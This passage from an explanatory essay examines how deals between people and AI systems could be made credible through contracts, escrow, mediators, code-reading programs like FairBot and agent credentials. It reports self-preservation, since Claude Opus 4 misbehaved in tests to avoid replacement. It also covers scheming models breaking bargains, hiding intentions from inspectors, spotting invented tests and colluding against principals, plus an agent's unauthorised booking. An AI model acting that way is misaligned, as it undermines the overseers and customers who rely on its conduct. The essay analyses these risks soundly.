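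Any contract must specify who its parties are. Forethought notes that the AI party might be a model's weights, a single running copy with particular instructions, or a larger system made up of many copies. If a company promised $1,000 to a model and ran 10,000 copies of it, a court would have to decide whether the company owed $1,000 or $10 million.

Contracts could bind AI systems as well as companies, but only while courts can seize a system's money or stop it from running. They wouldn't bind a superintelligence that no court could control. For weaker systems, contracts would make people's promises more believable, which is what Stastny and colleagues think is most lacking.

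### Promises to retired models

Anthropic has already made some promises about its models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them.

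Safety was one of Anthropic's reasons for these steps. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved to avoid being replaced when it had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if they find retirement less worrying. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (November 2025) that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

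Anthropic has since done more for one model than it had promised. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. The model had asked in its retirement interviews for a way to share its reflections, so the company gave it a blog. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company is not committing to do the same for every model.

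Customers can see whether Opus 3 is still available and whether its essays appear, but not whether Anthropic still has the weights of models it has withdrawn. Employees could find out, and so could an auditor if the company allowed it. A retired model can't check or complain if nobody runs it.

If Anthropic broke its promise to preserve a model's weights and deleted every copy, the loss would be permanent. It would harm the model, if a model has interests, and researchers who wanted to study it. Anthropic would lose credibility with users and staff, and perhaps with later models, but only if the deletion became known. The promise lasts only as long as the company, so it would not protect the weights if Anthropic failed and someone else acquired its assets.

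Anthropic describes keeping the weights as a low-cost step, so, like the roaster's small deliveries, it is weak evidence that the company would keep a harder promise. A future model could also consider that Anthropic dropped its harder pledge to pause development.

### Who can punish whom?

An AI system and a company differ in how long they last, what they can observe and what they can withhold.

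| | When an AI system makes the promise | When people make the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The developer can retrain or replace the model, and other copies may not know about the promise. | A company keeps its name and legal duties, but its leaders and policies may change. |
| Observation | People can inspect records and test copies, but can't reliably read intentions. | The model sees what its developer lets it see, so it depends on staff, courts or later models. |
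| Power | People can refuse to pay, or shut the system down, unless it becomes too powerful. | A model can refuse to help, but only if it learns of the breach while it is still in use. |
| Length of the relationship | A model may be in service for only a year or two. | A company may deal with many generations of models. |

For now, people have the advantage in every row of the table. They can get a model's help and check it before deciding whether to pay, so they don't need to trust the model very much. The model has to trust them far more, because it has usually given up its information by then.

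Developers could reduce this imbalance with Schelling's method of dividing a large bargain into small exchanges. Stastny and colleagues similarly recommend paying a model immediately for improvements it can demonstrate right away. Each payment would add to the evidence that people keep their word.

Stastny and colleagues guess that a secretly scheming AI system's chances of gaining power will rise sharply once AI systems can do all AI research by themselves. After that, the system might break a bargain that both sides previously had reason to keep, even if it is still owed a payment. People would be safer if they had received most of the system's help before that point.

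People also can't count on dealing with the same AI system repeatedly. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* looks mainly at one-off deals, though its author expects many of the barriers to remain when deals are repeated. Claude Opus 3 was in regular service for 22 months, so a model like it could be retired before a two-year promise came due. People could still reward it with money held in its name, but they could no longer punish it by refusing future business.

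A company that deals with one model after another has more reason to protect its reputation, unless it expects the deals to stop. It might expect this if it thought the next model would share its aims and help without payment. The company would then be in the same position as the roaster in his last month, and the current model would be safer if the money were already in the foundation's account than if it were promised for later.

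## What can enforce an agreement when reputation cannot?

Other devices can enforce an agreement where reputation fails. People who fear that a partner will change can withhold his reward until he has done his part. If they don't know what he is like, they can try to inspect him. If he could escape responsibility by changing his name, they can require a guarantor who couldn't. They still have to trust somebody in each case, but often for something that is easier to check.

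### Payment that waits for delivery

Like buyers on the dark web markets, the café owner can pay her $25 into escrow, and the holder returns it if the coffee doesn't arrive. The roaster then earns $10 if he delivers and nothing if he doesn't, so he has a reason to deliver even in his last month of business. She doesn't need to know how patient he is or whether he has changed since their last deal.

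She does need a holder who can tell whether he delivered. Suppose the holder pays him with probability a if he delivered and with probability b if he didn't. On average, he earns 25a − 15 by delivering and 25b by not delivering, so he does at least as well by delivering if a exceeds b by at least 0.6. A holder who pays after 95 per cent of deliveries and 20 per cent of failures is accurate enough. One who always takes the café owner's word may not be, because she could keep a sack worth $32 and recover her money by denying that it came.

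Waiting also costs the roaster money. If his monthly discount factor is 0.9, $25 paid in five months is worth less to him today than the $15 he spends on the sack, so he would refuse the order or raise his price. Escrow doesn't help with the $200 loan, because he needs that money immediately to buy his roasting machine. The café owner could instead require the right to seize the machine if he doesn't repay, but then her protection depends on its resale value.

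A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it under stated conditions. It removes the person who could run off with the deposits, as Evolution's administrators did. The program can check that a digital payment has arrived, but not that a sack contains good coffee, so somebody still has to report on the coffee. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that even a perfectly credible commitment can go wrong if the information fed into it is false.

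### A contract that makes cooperation pay

Escrow suits a trade in which one side pays and the other delivers. When two parties act at the same time, a contract that transfers money between them can give both a reason to cooperate. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) demonstrates this with a prisoners' dilemma in which a player who defects must pay the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

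| What the players do | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |
| One cooperates, the other defects | −3 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | −1.5 and −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2 and −2 | −2 and −2 |

The contract changes each player's better choice from defecting, which gains 1 without the contract, to cooperating, which gains 0.5 with it, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would have this effect. Both have a reason to sign, because they can expect −1 each with the contract and −2 each without it. They need no record of each other's conduct and no future dealings.

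The researchers also let learning programs propose contracts in more complicated games. In one, agents score points by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning scores nothing, so selfish agents neglect it. A contract allows one agent to give another points for each square of river it cleans. With a training method designed for contracts, the agents did about as well as, or better than, a single program that controlled all of them.

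In these games, the software adjusts the rewards automatically, so nobody can break a contract. Real parties could come close to this if each first paid 1.5 into escrow and the escrow holder gave a defector's deposit to a partner who had cooperated. The holder would need to be able to see what both of them did.

Contracts also take work to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) favours contracts that only transfer rewards, because a contract that specifies how the parties must act may have to cover every combination of actions in every situation.

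The benefits of a contract may be split very unequally. Whoever proposes the contract in the table could demand a signing fee of almost 1. The proposer would then get nearly 0 and the other player nearly −2, barely better than no deal. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, in general, the proposer can keep the whole benefit this way. AI models can also sign contracts that hurt them. When Tewolde and colleagues allowed contracts in their public goods game, Claude averaged about 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs.

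Players can also fail to adopt a good contract. In the same experiments, a contract took effect only if every player accepted it. Because no player could bring it into force alone, it was still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and then defect.

### Letting a mediator decide

A mediator can bring about cooperation without moving any money. Tewolde and colleagues, who credit the idea to a 2009 paper by Monderer and Tennenholtz, use mediators whose full plan is public. For the game in the table, the plan could be:

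- If both players delegate their decision, cooperate on behalf of both.
- If only one delegates, defect on that player's behalf.

If the other player delegates, a player who also delegates gets −1, while one who defects independently gets −2, because the mediator then defects too. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating gives the same payoff as defecting. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and does better if the other player also delegates.

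Mediation requires the players to give up control. The mediator has to make the move itself, which is easy if the move is a digital payment and hard if it is filling a sack in another town. The players must also understand the plan. In *CoopEval*, 80 to 89 per cent of the mediators that models proposed for the prisoners' dilemma and the trust game made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. But GPT-4o and Qwen, the weakest models in the study, often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen.

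A mediator who sees everyone's plans can exploit them. Sun and colleagues describe how the people who decide the order of trades on a blockchain can insert their own trade just before a customer's and profit from the price change. An auctioneer can do something similar when the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60, but an auctioneer who has seen both can invent a bid of $99 and make the winner pay that instead. Cryptographic methods that seal the bids can prevent some of this, though they add to the cost.

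### Programs that read each other

Escrow, contracts and mediators all make a party's disposition matter less. Computer programs could instead reveal their dispositions by letting others read their code.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out a simple case in 2004, which *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) restates. Two players each submit a program to play a single prisoners' dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, the two programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects. Neither player can therefore gain by changing programs, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

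If programs cooperate only when their code matches exactly, one extra space or a different programming language makes two equally cooperative programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) therefore introduced FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains why two FairBots do not get stuck, even though each is waiting to prove something about the other. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

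1. If a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true.
2. The FairBots' rule is simple enough for the formal system in which they search for proofs to establish step 1. The system can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, holds that whenever such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.
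4. A proof of S therefore exists. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements about the programs. It cooperates with FairBots written in other languages, and also with a program that cooperates with everyone. Its designers considered the latter a waste because FairBot could have exploited that program safely.

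The original FairBot can search for a proof forever. A practical version has to stop at some proof length, and if that limit is too low, two copies find no proof and defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) argues that they cooperate once the limit is large enough, but Levine lists the required size as an open problem.

A program can also run its opponent instead of proving something about it. Suppose a program cooperates outright 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates outright, which takes 20 programs on average. Every program before it in the chain then copies that cooperation. A program that always defects would get 0 in 5 per cent of games and −2 in the rest, an average of −1.9, which is worse than the −1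 it would get by cooperating.

Reading code can also reveal too much. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that discloses the information only to a counterpart whose own program is committed not to exploit it. They acknowledge that current systems lack such abilities and present their work as an upper bound on what cooperation could achieve.

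### What an inspector can't see

FairBot is a few lines long, while an AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Leskelä gives several reasons to expect that large neural networks will remain opaque even to other AI systems:

- Developers have made progress mainly by training larger systems in more complex environments, rather than by understanding the building blocks of thought. The results may be as messy as brains.
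- AI systems trained in different ways may have less in common than any two people, who share an evolutionary history and are adapted to cooperating with each other.
- If one system is much more capable than another, it may be able to hide its intentions.
- An agent could make itself easy to read after arranging something in its surroundings that will later let it cheat.
- Even if an inspector can explain an agent's past decisions, it may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a particular negotiation.

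Leskelä adds that researchers still can't fully explain the behaviour of a roundworm with 302 neurons, although they have mapped how its neurons connect. The comparison with an AI model is imperfect because the map largely leaves out the strength of those connections, while anyone who holds a model's weights can copy the model and run it in invented situations. But a model may recognise that a situation is invented, and tests can miss rare faults.

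A much more powerful system could perhaps inspect weaker ones on everyone's behalf. Leskelä doubts this would always be worthwhile, because the inspector might be very expensive to run and the agents would have to pay for it out of their gains from the deals. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could make agreements the way FairBot does. They don't think people could join in, because people can't read an AI system's decision process.

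Someone who can't understand a model can still check that it is the one she tested, because a cryptographic proof can show which model produced an output without revealing the model's weights. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that such proofs made models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 10 to 20 times slower. Those figures are old and are a poor guide to the slowdown for today's much larger models. Most systems relied instead on monitoring and penalties, which need less computation but fail when a single breach brings in more than the penalty takes away.

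A valid cryptographic proof would show the café owner that her purchasing agent still runs on the model it used when it built its record. It wouldn't show how the agent will behave in new situations, whether the invoice the agent read was genuine, or whether the operator will carry out the agent's decisions.

Operators may also refuse to share details of their models for commercial reasons. They could ask a mediator to vouch for them, but Sun and colleagues warn that the mediator could take a bribe to misreport what is running. No single customer would have the evidence to expose the false report.

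### Someone who can't disappear

Because an operator can abandon an agent's name, businesses may want to know who is responsible for the agent. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, an account of a November 2026 webinar by a company that sells digital credentials, uses the example of a traveller called Sarah, who gives her household AI assistant her airline login so that it can watch fares. The agent then spends 120,000 of her air miles. The airline can't tell whether Sarah, her husband or an intruder gave the order, or whether the agent acted on its own.

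A verified credential would answer part of this question. In the company's design:

1. A government, bank or airline issues Sarah a digital credential.
2. She uses it to authorise her agent.
3. The agent presents this authorisation, signed with its own key, whenever it acts.
4. The airline checks who issued the credential, whether anyone has altered it, and who stands behind the request.
5. Sarah can revoke the agent's authority at any time.

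Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent are related protocols for showing that a customer authorised a purchase. The speaker from Indicio, which sells technology for establishing who the customer is, argued that neither protocol does this independently. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he asks for proof of the agent's identity and of who deployed it, limits on what it may do, and a way to trace each action to a person who can withdraw permission.

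All of this establishes authority but not good faith. Suppose the café owner authorises an agent to spend up to $500 a month on coffee, and it buys poor beans from a roaster who secretly pays the agent's operator a commission. She loses money even though the credential is genuine and every purchase is within the limit. A credential could have helped more in another case that Biometric Update mentions. Meta employees testing the company's Muse agent complained that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If the seller had required proof of consent to that booking, it could have refused.

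Identifying the person behind an agent deters misconduct only if that person has to bear the loss. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts but holds the customers responsible for supervising them. This gives customers a reason to choose their agents carefully, but it gives operators a reason to improve the agents only if customers can recover their losses or switch operators. United announced on 11 November 2026 that it would block unauthorised agents, after problems that included unintended purchases and exposed personal information. This avoids the losses but also turns away customers whose agents cause no problems.

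Making the operator pay puts pressure on the person who can change the agent, but he can't pay more than he has. Suppose he could gain $8,000 by misusing customers' money, and there is a 50 per cent chance that a court would order him to pay $20,000. His expected penalty is $10,000, which is enough to deter him. If he owns only $5,000, the expected penalty falls to $2,500 and he gains by cheating. Compulsory insurance or a deposit would cover the shortfall, but honest operators would have to pay for it too.

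Credentials can create privacy and access problems. If an agent shows the same key everywhere, businesses can combine their records and track its owner. If they all check a central list, whoever runs the list sees every purchase and can cut the agent off. Indicio proposes that agents reveal only what each task requires and use a separate connection for each business. People who can't get a recognised credential would still be shut out.

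### Threats and cartels

The devices that make promises believable can also make threats believable. Suppose a criminal threatens to delete a café's customer records, which are worth $1,000 to the owner, unless she pays $500. Deleting them would take him $50 worth of effort and gain him nothing once she has refused. If he can still choose at that point, he has no reason to go ahead, so she can refuse safely. But if he shows her a program that will delete the records automatically unless the money arrives, she loses less by paying.

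Leskelä thinks simple automatic devices suit threats better than trade. A threat may need only one trigger and one response, while a useful trade agreement has to allow for many circumstances. More elaborate ways of proving one's intentions often need the other side's help, which a victim has no reason to give. A kidnapper also can't realistically get a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Someone who expects threats might therefore do well to refuse to examine evidence that they would be carried out.

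Automatic devices can also go off by mistake. Leskelä points out that nuclear deterrence, which relies on similarly simple mechanisms, led to near-launches because of unforeseen details such as unusual weather. A party that binds itself more tightly gives up the chance to correct such an error.

Cooperation between two parties may also harm a third. Suppose the players in the earlier table are the only two roasters in town, "cooperate" means keeping the price high, and "defect" means undercutting the other. The contract that made cooperation possible in the prisoners' dilemma now supports a cartel, and the cafés pay higher prices. Courts in many countries would refuse to enforce such a contract, but a smart contract, a mediator or a pair of FairBots could sustain the cartel without a court. Levine warns that agents able to read each other could collude against the people they work for in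 ways that people can't detect. Tewolde and colleagues also name collusion as a risk of their research.

### Where reputation still helps

These devices replace trust in a stranger with trust in whoever holds the money, carries out the plan, inspects the model or answers for the agent. Reputation may work better for these parties because there are fewer of them, they last longer and they do the same kind of job many times.

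| Whom people have to trust | What a useful record would show |
|---|---|
| Escrow holder | Correct release of sums as large as the one at stake, including disputed ones |
| Mediator | Actions that matched its published plan |
| Auditor | How often the systems it approved failed later |
| Operator | The conduct of all its agents, under a legal name with assets behind it |

An escrow holder may still be tempted to keep the deposits, as Evolution's administrators were, but releasing payments sooner reduces the temptation. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 sacks of coffee a month at $25 each and charges 2 per cent, which earns it $5,000 a month. If its costs are negligible and its monthly discount factor is 0.95, staying honest is worth $100,000 to it. If it keeps each payment for half a month, it holds about $125,000 and would gain more by stealing that money. If it releases payments after a week,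 it holds only about $58,000 and does better by staying honest. Customers should therefore consider how much money the firm holds relative to its earnings, as well as how long it has behaved well.

Reputation is less useful when nobody can see the misconduct. An auctioneer who invents bids can keep an excellent reputation for years, and so can a mediator who takes bribes to misreport which model is running. Sun and colleagues cite the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a warning against relying on one powerful intermediary, even one with a long-term reputation to protect. Customers have more evidence for judging a mediator if its plan and actions are public.

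An auditor's mistakes may take years to appear. If it approves an agent that first cheats two years later, the auditor's record will look perfect until then. Customers could compare auditors sooner by secretly giving each one agents with known faults and counting how many faults it finds. Finding 18 of 20 planted faults is better evidence that an auditor can catch faults than approving 1,000 agents without a complaint so far, although the test covers only faults that somebody thought to plant.
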